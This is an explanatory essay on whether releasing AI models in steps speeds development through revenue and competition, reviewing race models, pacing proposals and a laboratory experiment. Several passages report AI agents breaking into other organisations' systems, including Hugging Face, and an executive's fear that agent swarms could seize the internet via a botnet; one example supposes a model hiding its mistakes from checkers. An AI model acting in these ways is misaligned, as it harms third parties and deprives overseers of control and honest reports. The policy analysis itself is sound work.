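# Revenue and competition as causes of faster AI development under incremental release

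## Incremental release and the claim that it speeds up development

Incremental release, which companies often call iterative deployment, is the practice of releasing each somewhat more capable AI model to users before building or releasing the next. Users find a model's faults, the developer corrects what it can, and then it releases a stronger model. The time between releases is the release interval. Supporters defend the practice as the safest route to very capable AI because it reveals problems early. Critics object that each successful release also funds the next model and pushes competitors to hurry, which leaves developers less time to act on what they learn.

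The companies that come up most often in this argument are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). They compete to offer a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at a given date. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a single July issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered new models from three of them.

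Developers can release a model to varying degrees. Most frontier models run on machines that the developer controls, and customers pay for access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. Some models go to a few selected users first. Hiscott and colleagues reported that OpenAI, at the US government's request, previewed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" before releasing it to the public on July 9, 2026. A company can also use a model internally, including for AI research, and never release it. This is usually called internal deployment.

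### The case for releasing in steps

The best-known defence of incremental release is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, OpenAI meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and it wanted the world to reach them gradually. It argued that because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, a developer will probably plan better if it releases weaker systems and watches what happens. People and institutions then have time to see what the systems do, pass regulation, and work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The developer gets "a tight feedback loop", in which it finds faults in real use and corrects them before the next model. OpenAI wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, where the first system able to do great damage is also the first that anyone has had to manage.

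The argument for learning from incremental release depends on how smoothly AI improves, as OpenAI later acknowledged in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AI went from solving toy problems to world-changing ones in a single jump, developers would learn little from today's models about the ones that matter, and the right policy would be to treat every system with outsized caution. OpenAI reasoned that way when it first held back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which case the current model is the best available source of lessons for the next. Even so, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

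OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the position on November 18, 2026. He said that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the New York Times. Altman also described several recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents as learning experiences. The agents had broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the Hugging Face break-in involved unreleased models, as the Axios reporter Madison Mills noted in *Scoop* (2026), so the lesson did not come from incremental release to customers.

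In its 2023 essay, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment and said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. It also said that a slower transition is easier to make safe, and suggested that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models). The two sides agree that the speed of development matters, but disagree about how release affects it.

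### The objection, link by link

An early and clear statement of the objection came from the blogger Scott Alexander, in a reply to OpenAI's essay: Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Alexander's phrase is that fun chatbots "burn timeline". A chatbot may hurt nobody, but if building it advances the field, the dangerous systems come sooner. Alexander pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. For the people trying to learn how to control such systems, that meant eight years where they had counted on twenty. Alexander suspected the forecasters of overreacting, and the shift records what they believed, which is weak evidence about what OpenAI caused. The complaint was also about research and spending as much as about release. To put the blame on release itself takes a longer argument:

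1. A release brings revenue and attention. Customers pay for inference, the running of a trained model to answer their requests, and investors see a product that sells.
2. Sales, and the investment they attract, pay for the next and larger model. This is the funding channel. It fails if the developer would have found the money anyway, say from a rich parent company or from investors who care little about present sales.
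3. Rivals see the release and develop or ship sooner than they had planned. This is the rivalry channel. It fails if they were already going as fast as they could.
4. Dangerous capability therefore arrives earlier. That need not follow if something other than money or effort sets the pace, such as a shortage of chips.
5. Developers ship the next model before they have fixed what the last one revealed. A developer that holds the new model until the correction works breaks the chain here, however fast everything else has gone.

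Critics argue that incremental release speeds up AI development by bringing in funding and increasing competition. Either effect alone would support their claim, so a defender of incremental release who disputes it has to show that both are weak.

People in and around the industry describe both revenue and competition as speeding up AI development. In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and needed steadily better models to justify them. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion for the cost of scaling AI over five years, which developers can earn back only by outpacing competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes an outright race for market share and investor cash. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*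 (2026), Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, spoke of "constant leapfrogging" between developers and thought the pressure had helped drive progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), which reports the change in the context of a wider race to be first. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

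All of this shows that insiders feel competition, but not all competition comes from releasing models. Companies can also compete for investors or researchers with models they never release to customers.

One reply accepts that incremental release speeds up development and defends the acceleration. Scott Alexander reconstructed two versions of it on Astral Codex Ten. In one, careful developers should keep their lead now so that they can slow down later, when the models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. In the other, fast research today uses up the easy improvements, so that later progress has to wait for giant computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Alexander doubted both. Leads had not lasted, since at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. He also argued that a company that wanted gradual adaptation would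 release a model, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI, by contrast, had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was planning GPT-4 within months.

### Response time against time to danger

Here, a warning is an observed failure or dangerous ability in an AI system that gives reason to change course before worse harm occurs. Let R be the number of months from the warning to a working technical or legal correction, and let T be the number of months from the warning until a model arrives for which the same fault is dangerous. The warning helps only if the correction comes in time, meaning R is smaller than T.

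Suppose users discover that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work. The habit is only a nuisance in this model, but it would be dangerous in a later, more capable one. Researchers need eight months to develop and test a fix. If the later model is twelve months away, the fix will be ready four months before it arrives. If revenue and competition shorten that to six months, the model will arrive two months before the fix, even though the warning is just as clear and the researchers work just as fast. The developer must then either hold the model for two months or run it with the fault.

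With these numbers, a cut from twelve months to nine would have done no harm, because harm occurs only when T drops below R. But nobody knows R in advance, so every lost month raises the chance that T will drop below it.

The example leaves out the possibility that release may bring the warning forward, which matters a good deal to the defence. Suppose that without a public release, the company's own testers would have found the fault six months from now, and the dangerous model would have come in month eighteen. That leaves twelve months to respond. Release moves the warning to today. If it also moves the dangerous model to month twelve, there are still twelve months to respond. If it moves the model to month six, the warning comes six months earlier but the model comes twelve months earlier, which leaves only six months to respond. In general, release helps if it brings the correction forward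 by more than it brings the danger forward. A correction can come sooner either because the warning did or because more people are working on it.

With several developers, T runs until the first of them builds the dangerous model, and R runs until the last one that needs the fix has adopted it. T doesn't always end with a release, since a model can do damage from inside the company, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

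Legal responses are slower still. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* cites cars as a precedent for adaptation, saying they became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts and other systems around them. But cars had been on American roads for more than half a century before federal law required seatbelts in new ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree. Governments are slow partly because they take time to be convinced. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities improve quickly but evidence about risks emerges slowly, so governments can either act early and entrench measures that don't work or wait and leave people exposed.

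Some developers now estimate that T is about as long as in the example. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. This is one executive's worry rather than a measurement, but it explains why a difference of a few months in either direction is now worth debating.

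### More releases are not the same as faster progress

It is easy to hear "OpenAI now releases models more often" as "AI now improves faster". The two can come apart. Imagine a developer whose best model rises from 40 to 60 points on some scale over a year, at an even rate. It can release twice, in steps of ten points, or four times, in steps of five. Either way the 60-point model arrives in month twelve. If a fault first shows at 45 points, users of the quarterly releases meet it in month three, and users of the half-yearly releases only in month six. On these assumptions frequent release is pure gain for safety. The objection has force only if the extra releases also steepen the line, through the money they bring in or the rivals they stir up. (Customers may reward frequent releases for reasons of their own, which is a matter for sales data.)

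Capability can also grow without any release. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, which a count of launches would have missed. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

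Developers have therefore begun to publish pretraining loss, a measure that does not depend on launches. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and its loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times the earlier rate. The figures do not show what caused the acceleration, and earlier sales may well have paid for it. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared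 Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

### Faster than which alternative?

Whether incremental release speeds up development depends on what it is compared with, and people who disagree often have different comparisons in mind.

One alternative is for the developer to train as before but release new models less often, say once a year instead of three times. This would slow capability growth only if revenue or competition depended on how often models were released, and each release would bring users a larger jump in capability.

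Another option is to keep new frontier models for internal use only. Mills reported in November 2026, from more than two dozen sources close to the debates, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether to do this. Both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Stopping releases would end most direct sales of new models, though companies could still sell products built with them. It would not affect AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which Amodei blames for most of the recent acceleration. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Defenders of release add that withheld progress may reach the public as a sudden jump.

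Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both favour limiting all developers together instead. The general idea is called pacing, which means developing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed that developers commit to stop at a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Amodei wants speed limits set by law. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already petitioned Washington to back an international framework, reasoning that no company can risk slowing down alone. Measurement is a practical obstacle. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected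 that a naive comparison of perplexity is misleading because Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Even a working limit would restrict capability but not release, so companies could ship as often as they liked below it.

Whether incremental release speeds up development depends on what it is compared with. Development might well be faster under incremental release than under a common limit, but no faster than if the same companies trained the same models without releasing them. In that case, stopping releases would deprive the public of warnings without giving it any more time.

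Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the claim that incremental release speeds up AI development. Mathematical models can show when competition would make developers cut safety, but their assumptions still need checking. A race in a laboratory experiment and the records of other industries can show how people behave under such pressure, in settings somewhat removed from AI. Company accounts can show how much customers contribute to the cost of larger models, though not what investors would have paid without them. Sales data can show what the market rewards. Release dates show which developers moved after others, but their motives usually have to be inferred. Models that developers held back come closest to a direct test of the alternative to incremental release, but there are few of them.

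## What mathematical models of competing developers predict

Economists and philosophers have built several small mathematical models of companies racing to develop very capable AI. In these models, developers choose how fast to go or how careful to be, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The models are mostly relevant to how competition, rather than revenue, affects the speed of development.

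### Skimping on safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

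A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to end in disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, n teams balance these effects at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions.

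In the model's two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when both teams can see each other's capability, because the stronger team cuts its precautions as far as it must to stay ahead, and its lead is often small. Developers learn how capable their rivals are partly through releases, so this result is a reason against release.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a budget between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk of catastrophe on reaching AGI rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe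 would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In their model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk changes sign at the critical number of companies. With only a few competitors, extra money can make the outcome safer, because companies can afford safety work alongside capability work. Revenue can therefore shorten both the time to danger and the response time, and which effect is larger depends on how many companies are competing.

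### How Gan gets from a prize to a date

Neither model quantifies the months lost to competition. The economist Li Gan tried to do so in November in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

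Each developer divides its compute among inference for customers, capability research (work that makes models more able) and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and capability research has diminishing returns, so that four times the compute only doubles the pace. A developer that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent, therefore finishes only four months later, after 22 months instead of 18.

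The mathematical model represents danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At full speed, half of the hazard comes from having an AI model of a given ability in use, and it accumulates for as long as that model is in use. The other half comes from each step to a stronger AI model whose properties are still unknown. Over a full-speed takeoff, the two add up to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the increase in capability, which takes only about the last three months.

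Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of it at the baseline rate cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay therefore gives developers more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but it also means more months spent at each level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the added months raise it. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only add exposure and nobody in the model would want to slow down.

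In the model, developers compete for a commercial prize at the end of the takeoff worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead multiplies the odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

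Finally, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the stakes of all three, but each developer considers only its own stake when deciding how fast to go.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before someone accepts it:

- Under a common rule that sets one research share for every developer, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which is just the monthly discount rate. The prize drops out, because one of the three will win it whatever the common pace.
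- A racing developer counts a third of the harm, so for it the figure triples to 0.75.
- The racing developer would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5. Its threshold is about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the industry's.

In symbols, the racing threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r the discount rate, π the prize's share of industry value, and κ the "contest sensitivity", meaning how strongly a month's lead affects the odds. These are the outcomes in the baseline:

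| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with each counting all the harm its own speed does | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
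| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting 3.1 percent into Gan's formula for arrival dates. Gan reports the other figures.)

The headline comparison is 18 months against 69, but the 69-month case is close to a halt, in which developers would spend less than a thousandth of their compute on capability research and would still advance because of the growth in chips. The row with a 12-month limit is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei has asked for. If a warning arrived at the start of the takeoff and a correction took 24 months, the correction would come six months too late in the race but with six months to spare under the 12-month limit.

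The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that Gan attributes to the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. If developers first start counting all the harm their own speed does, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the harm gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent when the contest is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, or 44 percent on average.

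### What Gan put in by hand

The 18 months, like the 75 percent, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a result of modelling competition. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the contest sensitivity that makes this an equilibrium. Gan therefore inferred the strength of the contest from the speed of the race, that is, how much a lead would have to be worth for developers to race that fast.

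The result is quite sensitive to that fitted number, which nobody has measured. If the contest is half as decisive, so that a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 1.6, the developers spend 8 percent on capability research and take 29 months. If it is twice as decisive, they put everything they can into research and finish in under 15 months.

The 75 percent risk at full speed is also a scenario assumption, and a high one. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, though an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that doesn't. The contest's share when removed first falls with the assumed risk, to 35 percent at a full-speed risk of 15 percent and to zero at about 11.8 percent. Below that level, impatience and indifference to other people's losses are enough to make developers race at the assumed speed or faster, without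 any prize for arriving early. The survey medians are below that level, so someone who accepts both them and the model could conclude that the commercial prize isn't needed to explain the race.

The model's omissions matter more than its inputs for the argument about incremental release. Customers use 45 percent of the compute, but the developers' payoff includes no revenue from them, and compute grows at the same rate regardless of sales. The model therefore leaves out the effect of sales on funding. It isn't obvious whether including this effect would speed up or slow down development, because sales pay for chips, but serving customers uses chips that could have gone to research (Gan has a separate paper on how developers divide compute).

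The model also leaves out intermediate releases. The prize depends on when each developer reaches the end of the takeoff, not on what it releases before then, so the race would still last 18 months if every developer stopped all intermediate releases. The 51-month gap is the difference between competing and coordinating. It counts against incremental release only to the extent that releases cause it, for example by making customers or investors care more about who is ahead.

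### What slows the race and what doesn't

In the model, a developer that slows down alone gives the public very little extra time. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level under a common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. But by Gan's arrival formula, the rivals still finish after about 20 months, which adds only two months for a correction. Most of the fall in risk comes from one developer having almost stopped its research.

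Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company slowing down first. UChicago Harris reported that in their model, a company that credibly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan's algebra suggests why the models can differ. When a rival slows down, a developer is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and may have less to gain from further speed. Whether it then slows down or speeds up depends on the size of the prize relative to the value a developer keeps even if it loses. With three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if this ratio is above three to one and by speeding up if it is below. The baseline ratio is exactly three to one, so a small slowdown there has no effect on rivals. Whether a leading company can pull others towards safer practice, as Amodei hopes, thus depends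 partly on the size of the prize.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump published on September 29, 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. These commitments are voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and carry no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism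 and self-policing.

The Accord provides for safety audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed. In Gan's model the race therefore continues as before, because developers still gain as much from a lead. Audits could make developers devote more compute to safety, so Gan tried raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute at every developer. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. But the developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, which they take from customers, and the takeoff shortens from 18 months to about 16 (again by the arrival formula). With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

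This is a narrow view of an audit. A fixed safety share cannot represent an auditor who finds a dangerous fault and gets the company to hold back its AI model, and Gan says that the mathematical model doesn't measure how well the oversight works.

In the model, only a common rule or open publication slows developers to the coordinated pace. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead by moving faster. When a developer does more research, it also changes the shared hazard and its own arrival date in the same proportion, so the developer weighs the two against each other as the whole industry would. Research therefore falls to the same 0.06 percent.

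This does not support incremental release in its usual form, because rivals learn little about how to build a model from seeing what it does for paying customers. Open-weight release comes closer, since rivals get the trained parameters, but they get them late and without the training methods. Gan points out that a lag would bring back part of the contest, as would privately held research, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Gan does not list funding, which the model leaves out, but investors might not keep doubling the compute every six months if there were no prize for speed.

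### When developers can watch and respond

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep it. Real companies can change course when a rival does, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Two developers each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. When that developer is above it, both developers face a hazard that would permanently end all profits.

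A developer's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. If both race, each one's profit grows at α − β. If both move at the speed of safety, which is pacing in the strict sense, each one's profit grows at only g(α − β), but neither runs any risk.

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever capability is above the threshold. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2 per year, profits grow by 20 percent a year under racing and 10 percent under pacing. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, but it also adds the hazard, which acts like an increase in the discount rate. The two effects cancel when the hazard is (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent a year. With a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 10 times current annual profit at a hazard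 of 5 percent, 6.7 times at 10 percent and 4 times at 20 percent.

The 10 percent compares joint pacing with joint racing, and it should not be mistaken for the point at which competition stops producing a race. Pacing does become an equilibrium there. But racing remains an equilibrium too, until the hazard passes (1 − g)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, that happens at 25 percent a year. The model then has three regions:

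- Below 10 percent, the developers race, and they are better off racing.
- Between 10 and 25 percent, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. Both developers would prefer pacing.
- Above 25 percent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is.

Critics of competition worry about the middle region. A developer whose rival will race no matter what gains only a brief period of safety by slowing down, and it gives up its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races from the start, and this small loss is enough to keep the race going. The region also widens as profit depends more on being ahead. With α = 1 and β = 0.8, the lower limit is still 10 percent, but racing can persist up to a hazard of 50 percent.

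Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient developers all favour pacing. But a leader that is already far above the safety threshold would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing, even when it would have paced from a safer starting point. Developers may therefore have less reason to act on a warning that comes late.

Gan's baseline is a useful comparison, though a rough one because the two models' hazards have different shapes. Its 75 percent risk over 18 months is an average hazard of about 92 percent a year. With g = 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's developers would keep racing at that hazard only if α were above 1.85, and would pace at lower values. An α of 1.85 means that a year of racing multiplies a developer's profit more than sixfold if its rival stands still.

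Warnings can change the outcome by changing what developers believe about the hazard. Two developers who think it is 5 percent a year will race. If a release reveals a fault that convinces both of them it is 15 percent, pacing becomes possible, though not certain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. A mutual pause becomes stable once both states believe losing control would be harmful enough, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes this easier. Incremental release can therefore slow development through warnings, an effect the objection leaves out.

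### Hidden models and the case for prompt release

Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that can hide their progress. Suppose a new model earns money and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed deployment lag. A developer that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for the whole lag. With a lag of one year and g = 0.5, it is half a year's worth of full-speed progress ahead when the rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it never closes the gap.

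In the middle region, pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough. Under their formula, with the same numbers as before (α = 0.5, β = 0.3, a discount rate of 25 percent), pacing holds at a hazard of 12 percent a year if the lag is less than about eleven months. At 11 percent, the lag must be less than about five months. Below 10 percent no lag is short enough, and above 25 percent pacing holds at any lag.

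In these mathematical models, the best support for incremental release is that it lets companies see where their rivals stand. A promise to go slowly is easier to keep when others can quickly see a breach. If companies keep their best AI systems to themselves, such a promise is harder to trust.

But the benefit comes from visibility, which developers can provide without selling the model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside the company to report on internal progress before deployment. Measurements of unreleased models, like those Anthropic published in December, might also provide some of that visibility. If they are good enough, they could make progress visible without the revenue or attention that a launch brings. The mathematical model also assumes that a hidden AI model does no harm until it is deployed. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face,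 which shows that this assumption makes secrecy look safer than it is.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Knowing that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to cut precautions, and the rival has no later move with which to punish or reward it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race goes on indefinitely and each developer can respond to what the other does, so information makes threats and promises credible. Their model fits frontier developers better, because these developers compete again with every new AI model. But if one of them expects the next AI model to decide everything, Armstrong and colleagues' model applies again.

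### When competition pays for safety

In the models so far, competition reduces effort on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a market in which competition increases that effort for at least some of the companies. One provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot, which may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents damage the agency's reputation or lead to fines, and the agency can make them rarer by training the model further on its own data.

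An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Safety is worth more to each agency than to the industry as a whole, because part of the agency's gain comes at its competitors' expense. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (a substitutability of 0.5 in the model), a cut in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to an industry maximising its joint profit. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than the industry would choose. However, competition also reduces their profits, so a market with more agencies can still have less safety spending overall.

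The provider's safety work benefits every agency, but the provider has to bargain over fees and so collects only part of the value it creates. It may therefore underinvest in safety, even when the agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more.

Commercial release can shorten the response time for everyday faults because it puts the AI model in front of businesses that lose money when it malfunctions and will pay to fix it. This result provides little evidence about the race between frontier developers, since Tsoy's model has a single provider that isn't liable for accidents and leaves out catastrophic risks. The provider, which is likely to underinvest according to Tsoy's analysis, also builds the next frontier model.

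In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model companies that choose when to deploy. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a company may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment without having to experiment itself. A release might therefore sometimes make rivals wait, whereas the third link in the objection assumes that it makes them hurry.

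### The numbers that nobody has measured

Models of a race all assume that being first or ahead brings a developer a private reward, that a disaster would harm others too, and that each developer weighs only its own gains and losses. If the reward is large enough and the danger is not too great, developers move faster than they would under a binding agreement with one another. This supports the rivalry channel as a mechanism, even if no developer is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

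How much faster they go depends on a few quantities that the modellers assume or fit to a scenario. The most important is what a month's lead is worth, which appears as κ and the prize in Gan's model and as α and β in Fudenberg and Koh's. Others are the hazard, and how much safety researchers learn in an extra month. None of these economists estimates any of them from the behaviour of AI companies. (A game of release timing fitted to sales data does exist, but it addresses the pressure to release often.)

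The models give less support to the funding channel, in which revenue from releases pays for further development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model the effect of more money but not its source. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers earn profits throughout, but development is free, so the profits don't fund it. No race model has developers use sales revenue to buy chips for their next AI system, and none compares the same race with and without intermediate releases.

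## Evidence from a laboratory race and from other industries

People in a race may not behave like the calculating developers in these models. A 2026 laboratory experiment tested this with small sums of money. Older studies have looked at hurried work in science, drug regulation and software, and at how companies fund research.

### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and gave each the role of a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. They then saw each other's choice and progress. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later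 one, for an expected length of nine rounds.

In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Most of the money was in a prize of 100 units (£2) for the player who had gone furthest, and tied players split it.

Unsafe choices put a player's own winnings at risk. At the end, a winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

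Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the following expected earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two players who play Safe earn more than two who play Unsafe. But an agreement to play Safe is fragile, because a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe in a single round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that one round carries a risk of less than 7 percent.

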